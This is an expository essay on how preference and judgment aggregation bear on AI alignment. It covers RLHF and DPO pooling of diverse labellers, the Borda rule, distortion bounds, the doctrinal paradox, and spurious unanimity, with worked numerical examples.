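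Jerison also examined a well-known model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which the representative would give up 42 per cent of initial consumption to raise its annual growth from 3 to 6 per cent. Even in examples designed to make the disagreement in such models about as large as possible, it stayed below 3.4 per cent, although one might suspect that no real person shares so strong a preference for growth.

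These limits support using a representative consumer only where one exists, and Jerison adds that many communities have none. Even a representative who never contradicts a unanimous population gives more weight to richer people, because they buy more. Jerison (2023) proves in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* that a representative can exist even when the distribution of income is not optimal under any social welfare function.

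Average purchases alone aren't enough to tell whether the representative is a good guide to welfare. Maes and Malhotra (2024) show in *Beyond the Mean* that almost any individual behavior is consistent with the average, but that knowing the variance as well narrows the possibilities. They use information like the variance to test whether a population has a representative whose preferences track welfare.

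### One score for thousands of labellers

When developers adjust a language model with labellers' pooled comparisons, they fit a reward, which assigns a number to each answer. They use the logistic choice model as if one person had made all the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical" user. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that when people with different utilities each follow the logistic model, their pooled choices generally don't follow it. No single reward can then fit the data exactly.

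Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 0.2 units of utility, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 3 units. The average difference in utility between A and B is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 3 = −1.08, so B is clearly better by total utility. The share of comparisons that A wins depends on b, the consistency of people's choices.

| | b = 10 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority members who choose A | 88% | 55% |
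| Minority members who choose A | almost 0% | 5% |
| All choices that favour A | 53% | 35% |
| Fitted reward of A minus that of B | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| True average difference on the same scale | −10.8 | −1.08 |

At b = 10 the fitted reward favours A, the wrong answer. The minority already chooses B almost every time, and would do so even if its preference were only a third as strong, so its choices don't reflect most of that preference's intensity. At b = 1 the majority's weak preference barely affects its choices, and B wins. The result switches from B to A at about b = 8. More consistent labellers therefore make this record a worse guide to total utility, though a single person's choices between A and B would still give the right order.

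A better analysis of the same data could not fix the problem. If everyone preferred A by about 0.011, then with b = 10, A would also get a 53 per cent share. The two populations would produce identical records, but in this one A would be the better answer. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when a population contains at least two types of people, anonymous comparisons don't determine which answers have the highest average utility, however many comparisons there are.

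### The Borda rule

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. These scores come from the Borda rule, an old voting method in which voters rank the answers, each answer earns a point for every answer ranked below it, and the answer with the most points wins. With pairwise comparisons, an answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

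At the best fit, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each option, even if it gets individual pairings wrong. Suppose all options face the same mix of opponents. An option with a higher reward then has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, and so a higher predicted share of wins. Since the predicted shares match the actual ones, the option with the highest reward won the largest share of its comparisons.

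In the town, the Borda rule can select the compromise that nobody names as a favourite. If residents choose with b = 1 and compare all pairs of buildings equally often, the combined building wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the pool and 67 per cent of those with the library, so it has the highest score. If residents always choose the building they prefer, the pool wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each alternative and comes first, although the combined building has a much higher average utility.

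### How much utility the standard method can lose

Gölz and colleagues worked out how bad this can get. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and follows the logistic model. The system receives a huge number of comparisons, each between two options drawn at random, but not anyone's utilities. Because utilities now run from 0 to 1, b determines how reliably a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0. If they do so 99 per cent of the time, b is about 4.6.

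The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward function to people's choices and then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. If nothing limits this training, the model always gives the Borda winner. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

A maximal lottery is a way of choosing between options at random, and it can be explained with a game. Two players each name an option, and each scores the share of people who prefer their option minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A player who draws from a maximal lottery does not lose on average, whatever the opponent names. If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the lottery always picks it.

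Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of maximal lotteries is exactly

D(b) = (b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

and that no method can guarantee less when each person makes only one comparison and there are many options. For b = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so people get at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility. The Borda rule is worse in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion always exceeds D(b) and is at least about b when b is large, but could only prove that it is at most D(b) squared. Alipour and Goyal later lowered that ceiling to 2 × D(b). At b = 4.6, these results put the Borda rule's distortion between about 3.1 and 4.7.

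D(b) measures how far the logistic curve bends. When b is 4.6, the chance of choosing the better option rises at a rate of 1.15 per unit of utility when the utility gap is very small. Across a gap of a whole unit, the chance rises from 50 to 99 per cent, an average rate of only 0.49. A unit of weak preference can therefore affect the recorded choices 1.15/0.49 = 2.34 times as much as a unit of strong preference. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option on average. The best option therefore can't have more than 2.34 times the lottery's average utility, because it would then win more than half of those comparisons even if the preferences for it were strong and those against it weak.

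The Borda rule can lose more because it ranks two options by their results against all opponents, not just against each other, so the bend in the curve can distort the results of both. Neither rule would have helped in the example with answers A and B, where b = 10, because with two options both rules follow the majority of choices and pick A.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population whose record contains no information. Suppose there are 100 options and b is 4.6. About 19 per cent of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 81 per cent value that option at 0 and all the others at 0.1.

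The minority chooses the special option over any other 99 per cent of the time, and the majority chooses it 39 per cent of the time, so overall it wins exactly half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other options, so comparisons among them also split evenly. The record of choices therefore can't show which option is special, even though that option has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others has 0.08. A system using this record can only guess which option is best, and with 100 options it will nearly always be wrong.

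If each person makes several comparisons and the system knows which ones came from the same person, it could detect that some people keep choosing the special option. Common voting rules don't use this information. Gölz and colleagues extend the result to every rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of options, to an option that loses every head-to-head vote. They adjust the example so that the special option narrowly loses to all the others. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both have this property. Many people would consider it desirable, but here it limits the probability of choosing the option with the highest average utility.

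### When votes add up to utilities

The loss would disappear if people's choice probabilities increased linearly with their utilities. Gölz and colleagues cite a model that Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia studied in 2011, in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and each person votes for one option with a probability equal to its utility. Someone who values three options at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 votes for them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. An option's expected number of votes is then the sum of everyone's utility for it, so with enough voters, the most common choice is the option with the highest total utility.

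In the town, a pool supporter values the pool at 10, the library at 0 and the combined building at 9. Dividing each value by the total of 19 gives probabilities of 0.53, 0 and 0.47. If all 100 residents voted with probabilities like these, the expected votes would be 29 for the pool, 24 for the library and 47 for the combined building. Copying the most common choice would therefore lead to the combined building, which is the best option. Frequency matching would lead to it only 47 per cent of the time, for an average utility of 6.9 instead of 9.

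Like giving everyone's utilities the same range, making them add up to 1 removes any difference in how much people care overall.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

When developers train a model to maximise a reward, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the pretrained model, because otherwise it might produce strange text that scores well. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which standard imitation training also uses. Gölz and colleagues therefore also compare each method with the best policy within the permitted distance.

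Nash learning still has a distortion guarantee of D(b) under this limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b. Suppose there are three answers and b = 10. Almost everyone values the first answer at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, but one person in 1,000 values the second at 1 and the others at 0. The third answer appears in comparisons 2,000 times as often as either of the others.

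The first answer wins 0.06 per cent of its comparisons with the third, while the second wins 0.10 per cent because it has a few keen supporters. The second answer therefore gets a higher reward than the first, even though people prefer the first in 73 per cent of direct comparisons between the two. If the pretrained model almost never gives the third answer, and the limit prevents training from making it common, RLHF selects the second answer, which has an average utility of 0.001, over the first, which has 0.1.

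This failure depends on most comparisons involving an answer that the model almost never gives. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own answers, which would reduce this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the compared answers follow the same distribution as the model's answers. The verdict on RLHF is also disputed. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

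The choice of pairs matters even more when some options mostly face particular opponents. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF then has no upper limit, whatever the value of b. They see the same risk for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting one logistic model to visitors' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may depend partly on which models it chose to pair.

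A good average can also hide a poor result for some groups. The guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not extend to subgroups. The paper examines whether a chatbot that tailors its answers to what it knows about each user, such as their settings or past conversations, could achieve the same guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

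### Middling answers and unstable rankings

Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. They show that DPO still follows the Borda rule, in the sense that the answer with the highest Borda score gets the largest increase in probability relative to the pretrained model.

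One consequence is that the system can favour mediocre answers. Suppose three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group that wants long | Group that wants short | Group that wants medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With b = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with either alternative, so DPO favours it. Two groups mildly prefer the medium summary to a long one, and together they slightly outweigh the group that strongly prefers long. The same happens when it is compared with a short one. In the town, by contrast, the compromise was nearly as good as everyone's favourite and deserved to win. The Borda score can't reliably distinguish such a compromise from a dull answer that few people like much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social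 Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some chatbots seem to give a "safe average" of possible answers, though deliberate safety training could have the same effect.

Another consequence is that irrelevant answers can change the ranking. Suppose one of two equal groups values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, at 5. DPO ranks it above the first answer when the third has a 2 per cent chance of being drawn for a comparison, but below the first when that chance is 4 per cent. Nobody's preferences have changed, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

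To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated political groups' utilities from how often each group chose each answer. For 306 questions (20 per cent), changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 of these it could change the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

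One survey question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda rule put the third of four answers first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average utility favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". This analysis shows that the rankings can be fragile with realistic patterns of opinion. It doesn't measure how much utility people would lose, because the utilities come from a model of how people choose, and because a group doesn't have to choose one answer to a question about each person's own plans.

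### Linking answers to people

A little information about who made which comparison can reduce the error. The fitted model treats the average of many people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of a person with average utilities. The two differ because the logistic curve bends, and the difference depends mainly on how much people's utility gaps vary. This variance can be estimated from pairs of comparisons by the same person, but not from anonymous comparisons. Knowing it makes the average more informative, as it does with consumer demand.

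Shirali and colleagues used such pairs to add a correction to DPO. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility. The correction is approximate, and its accuracy depends on how strongly people disagree.

With much more information, the exact answer becomes available. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair independently, and the system keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. In the logistic model, a person's odds of choosing A over B are exp(b × gap), where the gap is their utility for A minus their utility for B. To get the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B, we multiply the individual odds:

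exp(b × gap₁) × exp(b × gap₂) × … = exp(b × sum of all gaps)

The unanimous cases therefore reveal the sum of utilities. Suppose three labellers prefer A by 0.2 and two prefer B by 3, the same proportions as before. The utility gaps, A minus B, sum to −5.4. With b = 1, the five labellers unanimously choose B about 220 times as often as they unanimously choose A. The method also gives the right answer at b = 10, where the pooled record gave the wrong one. However, most of the data goes unused, because the five labellers agree on about 8 per cent of occasions at b = 1 and about one in 600 at b = 10.

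This waste is hard to avoid, because Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any direct training method of this kind that reliably finds the optimum must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. Training on unanimous labels brought a modest benefit in their test, which used the language model Llama-3-8B and simulated labellers who cared only about the length of the text. A reward model trained this way ordered 93.9 per cent of test pairs correctly by average utility, compared with 89.6 per cent for one that ignored the differences between labellers. For DPO, the share rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent.

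### Maximising the reward or sampling from it

A developer can use a fitted reward in two ways. The system can always give the answer with the highest reward, or it can give each answer as often as the fitted model predicts people would choose it.

The two policies give the following results in the example where 60 per cent of people prefer A by 0.2 and 40 per cent prefer B by 3. The loss is how much lower people's average utility is than if they always got B.

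| Policy | Chance of A, b = 10 | Loss, b = 10 | Chance of A, b = 1 | Loss, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward | 100% | 1.08 | 0% | 0 |
| Sample from the fitted probabilities | 53% | 0.57 | 35% | 0.38 |

Maximising does better than sampling when the reward ranks the answers correctly, and worse when it doesn't. At b = 10, the rewards differ by only 0.11, so a sampler picks the two answers almost equally often, while a maximiser always picks the one with the higher reward.

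The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model creates a range of policies between these two. According to a standard formula that Shirali and colleagues use, the best policy under the penalty gives answer y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

where p₀(y) is its probability under the pretrained model, r(y) is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the pretrained model gives A and B equally often and λ is 1, this is the same as sampling from the fitted probabilities. As λ shrinks, the policy approaches maximising. With b = 10, the chance of A is 53 per cent when λ is 1, 76 per cent when λ is 0.1, and over 99.9 per cent when λ is 0.01.

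The result also depends on the model's pretraining text. Suppose the pretrained model gives A only 10 per cent of the time. With b = 10 and λ = 1, the trained model gives A 11 per cent of the time, although 53 per cent of the labellers' choices favoured it. The final policy combines the habits of the people who wrote the pretraining text with the preferences of those who compared the answers, and λ controls how much influence each group has.

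## Majority answers that contradict one another

The comparisons so far have taken one decision at a time. But many questions are connected, so the answers to two can settle a third. A system that imitates a crowd on each question separately can give answers that cannot all be true, even when every person in the crowd is consistent. Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine people's answers to connected questions, and its standard example comes from the law.

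### Three judges and a contract

A court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid (p) and the defendant broke it (q), so liability is the statement "p and q". Three judges answer as follows.

| | p: valid contract | q: contract broken | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
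| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Suppose that, of three judges, Judges 1 and 2 accept p, Judges 1 and 3 accept q, and only Judge 1 accepts both. The majority then accepts p and accepts q but rejects their conjunction, even though each judge applies the law correctly. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each majority answer. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this pattern the doctrinal paradox.

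The pattern can also occur in large groups and with clear majorities. If 70 per cent of a large population accept p, 70 per cent accept q, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 49 per cent accept both. If 79 per cent accept each of three unrelated statements, just under half accept all three.

### What an imitator would answer

A system that copies the most common answer to each question reproduces the contradiction. Its answers are that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable.

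Frequency matching does little better if the system draws each answer independently. It then accepts p with probability 2/3, q with probability 2/3 and liability with probability 1/3. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers are contradictory.

| p | q | p and q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27 |
| yes | no | yes | 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27 |
| no | yes | yes | 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/27 |
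| no | no | yes | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 |

The system therefore contradicts itself 13 times in 27 (48 per cent), and its most likely set of answers is the same contradictory set that the majority gives.

Drawing one judge at random and copying all three of that judge's answers never produces a contradiction, because each judge's answers are consistent. This system also accepts p two thirds of the time, q two thirds of the time and liability one third of the time, so testing the two systems one question at a time would show no difference between them. A frequency matcher can be equally consistent without drawing a person if it takes account of its earlier answers. After accepting p, it uses only the answers of the two judges who accept p, so it accepts q half of the time, and then it gives the verdict that follows. If it doesn't retain its earlier answers between hearings, the contradictions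 return.

Copying the mean choice can also fail. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's GDP per worker, number of workers and GDP. The GDP must be the product of the other two numbers.

| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
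| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

The mean estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but the mean estimate of GDP is 3,016 billion. The medians imply 2,756 billion, but the median estimate is 2,900 billion. If GDP were the sum of productivity and employment instead of their product, the means would be consistent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but the medians might still not be.

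### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and some cleverer rule would avoid it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can do so under three conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual answers.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference which person gave which set of answers.
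3. Systematicity: the group's answer to a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose questions include two unrelated statements, their conjunction and the negations of all three. Under any rule that meets the conditions, the group will sometimes leave a question unanswered, accept both a statement and its negation, or fail to accept something that follows from the statements it has accepted.

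The example of the three judges shows why. Two accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Since these statements have equally many supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat them alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it denies p and denies q but accepts "p and q", which is also a contradiction. For any larger odd number of people, we can add pairs in which one person accepts p, q and "p and q", and the other rejects them all. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the original three statements, so their support stays equal. With an even number, List and Pettit construct a tie between "p and q" and its negation.

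With an odd number of people, copying the most common answer meets all three conditions and answers every question, but the answers can contradict one another. The theorem covers only rules without randomness, so it doesn't rule out random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn person supplies all the answers. That rule meets all three conditions as applied to probabilities, and its answers are always consistent. Frequency matching on each question separately gives each answer the same probability as random dictatorship does, but doesn't guarantee consistency across questions.

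Systematicity is a strong requirement, and *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) examines what happens with and without it. If a rule without randomness satisfies systematicity and universal domain and always gives complete, consistent answers, it must either always copy one fixed person or always say the opposite of one fixed person. This result depends on two conditions, both of which the judges' questions meet. First, there must be a set of at least three statements that is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one statement is removed, such as p, q and "not both". Second, a set of this kind must become consistent when an even number of its statements are reversed, as this one does when p and q are reversed.

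Dietrich and List then replaced systematicity with two milder conditions. Independence requires the group's answer to a statement to depend only on people's answers to that statement, though each statement may have its own rule. The unanimity principle requires the group to accept whatever everybody accepts. Copying one fixed person is again the only possibility, but this result needs the statements to be more tightly connected. A chain of inferences, with help from other statements on the list, must lead from each statement to every other.

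Rankings of three or more options have such connections. Suppose one resident ranks a pool above a library above a park, a second ranks library, park, pool, and a third ranks park, pool, library. By two to one, the residents prefer the pool to the library, the library to the park, and the park to the pool. If the answer to each comparison were drawn independently at these frequencies, the three answers would form a circle, in one direction or the other, a third of the time. Dietrich and List use the case of rankings to derive Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining them, for people who are never indifferent between two options.

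The judges' questions are less tightly connected, because rejecting one claim never requires accepting another. A court could therefore accept p, q or liability only when every judge accepts it, and reject it otherwise. This rule satisfies independence, unanimity and anonymity, and it never produces a contradiction, since all the judges accept liability exactly when they all accept both p and q. But it lets a single judge block any claim. In the example, the court would answer no to all three questions, a combination that no judge supports.

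A related result in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper covers numbers as well as yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't apply to averages. One of its conditions is that the group's answer stays the same when another person switches to that answer. An average can fail this condition. If half of a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15.

### Ways to restore consistency

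The most popular remedy is the premise-based procedure, in which the court votes on p and q and derives the verdict from the results. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that a group can set up this procedure so that it always gives complete and consistent answers. In the example, the court accepts p and q and finds the defendant liable, against the opinion of two of the three judges.

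The premise-based procedure can even approve something that everyone opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects only one of these claims, a different one in each case. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but the procedure approves it because two of the three accept each claim. Selecting an option that everyone thinks is worse also violates the Pareto principle.

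Another problem is that somebody has to decide which statements are the premises. This is easy in contract law, but List and Pettit observe that one person's conclusion may be another person's premise. A person may be more certain that a verdict is wrong than that any argument for it is right. Dietrich and List think that complex systems such as the economy or the climate may offer no clear way to choose. The procedure also lets judges gain by voting dishonestly. If Judge 2 cares most about the defendant not being held liable, that judge can falsely deny that the contract was valid. The majority then rejects that premise, and the defendant is not held liable.

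Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant is found not liable without any dishonest voting. But the court then has no collective opinion about the contract or the breach. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) considers this perhaps acceptable in law but unacceptable as a general method. When liability requires both premises, the conclusion-based procedure is also more cautious than the premise-based one. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that any conjunction accepted under the conclusion-based procedure is also accepted under the premise-based one, but not the reverse.

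When a conclusion needs only one of its premises, the comparison reverses. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes a court that must order a retrial if there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. A majority therefore supports a retrial, even though a majority rejects each reason for one.

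A court could instead settle the questions in a fixed order, letting each answer restrict the later ones. If it votes first on p and then on liability, it accepts p, rejects liability, and must conclude that the defendant did not break the contract. If it starts with q instead of p, it must conclude that the contract was not valid. This method guarantees consistency, but whoever sets the order can determine the result.

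The last method chooses the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' answers. The simplest measure of distance is the number of answers that differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies this measure to the three judges. Each judge's set differs from the other two by a total of four answers, while "no" to everything differs from the three sets by a total of five, so the judges' sets tie for closest.

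Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected that this measure counts some disagreements twice. Judges 1 and 3 differ over p, and their disagreement about liability follows from that. If we count only the changes needed to move from one consistent set to another, Judge 1's set is one step from each of the other two, which are two steps from each other. Judge 1's set then has the lowest total distance and wins outright.

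| Method | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the most common answer to each question | yes | yes | no |
| Vote on the premises | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | no answer | no answer | no |
| Settle p, then liability | yes | no | no |
| Settle q, then liability | no | yes | no |
| Nearest set, counting answers | tie | tie | tie |
| Nearest set, counting coherent changes | yes | yes | yes |
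| Accept only unanimous claims | no | no | no |

All of these results come from the same nine recorded answers, so those answers don't determine what the court as a whole believes. A system that restores consistency has to add its own judgement about which answers take priority.

A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions unanswered. List and Pettit describe a rule for k questions under which the group accepts a statement or its negation only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. Fewer than 1/k of the members then disagree with each accepted answer, so at least one member agrees with all of them, and they must be consistent. For the judges' three questions, an answer needs the support of more than two thirds of the judges. Each majority answer has exactly two thirds, so the court would answer none of the questions.

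Majority answers are sometimes consistent without any remedy. This happens when a group has an odd number of members and they can stand in a single line so that, for every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle. List and Pettit suggest that discussion may move a group towards this pattern. A system that learns from past records cannot arrange a discussion, but it can check whether the majority answers in its records conflict.

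### When the questions have correct answers

When the questions concern facts, accuracy can help us choose between procedures. Suppose a court has 101 judges who reach their opinions independently, and each is right about each premise 60 per cent of the time. If the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, the majority gets each premise right about 98 per cent of the time, so the premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable about 96 per cent of the time. But each judge accepts both premises only 36 per cent of the time, so a direct vote on liability gives the right verdict less than 1 per cent of the time.

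A direct vote can also be more accurate than the premise-based procedure. With only three judges, and a contract that was valid but not broken, a direct vote correctly clears the defendant 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the premise-based procedure. The direct vote does better because the court finds the defendant liable only if at least two judges are each wrong about the breach and right that the contract was valid.

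Dietrich and List (2026) extend the jury theorem to connected questions. If the theorem's assumptions hold for every question, a large group's majority answers are very unlikely to contradict one another, because they are very likely all correct, and correct answers are consistent. The 101 judges don't meet these assumptions, since they are competent on the premises but not on the conclusion.

### Shared verdicts and shared principles

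Ethical questions can have the same structure. Suppose three members of an ethics committee agree that a medical trial should stop if it is too dangerous, if the volunteers did not properly consent, or if the results would be useless, and should otherwise continue. Each member believes the trial has exactly one of these faults, but each names a different one. All three say the trial should stop, but by two to one they also say that it is safe enough, that the volunteers properly consented, and that the results would be useful.

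A system that copies the most common answers would stop the trial while denying every reason for doing so. If it instead drew each answer independently, it would give this combination of answers 8 times in 27. The premise-based procedure would continue the trial against everyone's judgement. Copying only the verdict follows the committee's wishes but leaves it without a reason to give the researchers. One unanimous verdict is also a poor guide to similar cases. If new consent forms removed one member's objection, the committee would still stop the trial by two votes to one. If better safety measures also removed a second member's objection, the committee would let the trial continue.

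Pettit notes that groups often settle matters in this way, with people accepting a common decision for their own reasons. He borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for this, an incompletely theorized agreement. Agreement may also rest on opposed beliefs and opposed values that cancel out, and such agreement is harder to defend.

People may also share principles but disagree about what to do. Three relatives may all believe that doctors should be honest and should spare dying patients needless distress, but disagree about whether a doctor should reveal a hopeless prognosis because they rank the two principles differently. The premise-based procedure cannot produce a verdict here, since the principles they share do not determine one. Only a vote on the priorities or on the case itself would settle the question.

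The disagreement may instead be about facts. Kornhauser and Sager describe a community where everyone agrees that radical cuts in car emissions would be right if the greenhouse effect would otherwise soon do drastic harm, but some doubt that it will. A system that copied the majority's verdict would also copy its opinion of the forecast, and could be badly wrong by the community's own principles.

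### Whether a group needs one coherent view

One reply is that a group is not a person and need not think like one. Kornhauser and Sager illustrate this with three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food than the rib restaurant, and Lisa and Jane think the opposite. Patricia and Lisa choose by quality, but Jane chooses by convenience and prefers the bistro because it is around the corner.

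Most of the friends think that quality should decide, and most think that the ribs are better, yet most want to go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager call the case "paradoxical in form only" and say that the friends should go to the bistro, since Jane's reasons are her own business. They add that majority rule treats the friends as equals and roughly maximises their total welfare, though whether it does maximise welfare depends on how strongly each friend cares.

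They distinguish preferences like these from judgements, which are meant to be correct by some standard outside the speaker. Lisa has no reason to change her taste in food when she learns that Patricia's is different. A judge who thinks a contract was invalid can be mistaken, and a court's reasons matter in a way the friends' do not. On this view, contradictions between the reasons and the result do little harm when a system chooses dinner for a group, but they are a serious fault when it decides a legal case.

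Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, asks whether a group should apply the discipline of reason to each member or to the group as a whole. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that groups with a purpose must do the latter, which Pettit calls collectivising reason. Such a group has to justify its decisions to its members and to outsiders, which it cannot do while rejecting what its own stated principles imply. A group that avoids discussing principles still faces this problem, because its past decisions accumulate and eventually restrict a new one. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then must decide in September whether to cut other spending.

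Kornhauser and Sager accept that coherence is attractive but deny that it supports Pettit's preference for the premises. In a paradoxical case, a group can follow its votes on the reasons or its votes on the outcome, but not both. Wanting the group to behave like a single rational person is not a reason to choose one over the other. This objection seems right, and Pettit's account itself allows a group to revise a premise instead of its conclusion. Still, Pettit's argument shows why a group that has to act on its answers must resolve the contradiction.

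The party example shows that yes-or-no answers leave out how much each member values each option. Suppose the party can afford either promise alone, but keeping both would require cuts elsewhere, and its three members are divided in the same way as the judges. Majorities then support lower taxes and more defence spending but oppose the cuts. A planner who adds up utilities avoids this contradiction by comparing whole budgets that the party can afford. Suppose each member values their favourite budget at 10. The two budgets that keep only one promise are each one member's favourite and are worth 2 to the other two members, so each totals 14. If the budget that keeps both promises is worth 7 to each of the two members who oppose it, it totals 24 and is the best of the three. If it is worth only 1 to each of them, it totals 12 and is the worst. The members would give the same yes-or-no answers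 in both cases.

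## Unanimous choices made for conflicting reasons

When everyone in a group makes the same choice, copying individuals and copying the most common choice both repeat it. That choice may not maximize total utility, even if each person chose sensibly. This can't happen when people agree on the probabilities, because an option that raises everyone's expected utility must also raise the sum. But people with opposite values can make the same choice if they also disagree about the facts, and that choice can be bad for the group whatever the facts turn out to be.

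### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. One will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. He therefore expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

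from fighting and 0 from backing out. Both men fight, and so does a system that copies them.

A planner who adds up utilities would call the duel off, because whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, an average of −2. The planner therefore doesn't need the odds of winning, which are even when the men's beliefs are averaged. Only a planner who gave one man more than five times the other's weight could decide differently.

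The ex ante Pareto principle, which applies to people's expectations before the outcome is known, requires the planner to prefer the duel. The ex post principle applies to the outcomes and doesn't settle the choice, since each outcome is good for one man and fatal for the other. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because the men agree only when their opposed beliefs offset their opposed values. Each man wants the duel only if he believes his chance of winning is above 5/6, so they could not both want it if they shared the same beliefs.

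The men's choice alone doesn't reveal any of this. Suppose each man thinks he has an even chance and values dying at only −0.8, because he would find backing out almost as bad as death. He again expects 0.10 from fighting, but now the two utilities add up to 0.2 whoever wins, so fighting is best in aggregate. Offering the men bets on the result would not easily distinguish the two cases, because money would be of little use to a man if he died. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes the general difficulty that choices reveal beliefs only if we assume an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world.

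### How little disagreement it takes

Philippe Mongin found a general way to construct such cases in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). One person prefers outcome c, and another prefers outcome c′. The first thinks an event E is more likely than not, and the second thinks it is less likely than not. Option a leads to c if E happens and to c′ otherwise, while option b does the reverse. Both people prefer a because each thinks it is more likely than b to produce the outcome they prefer.

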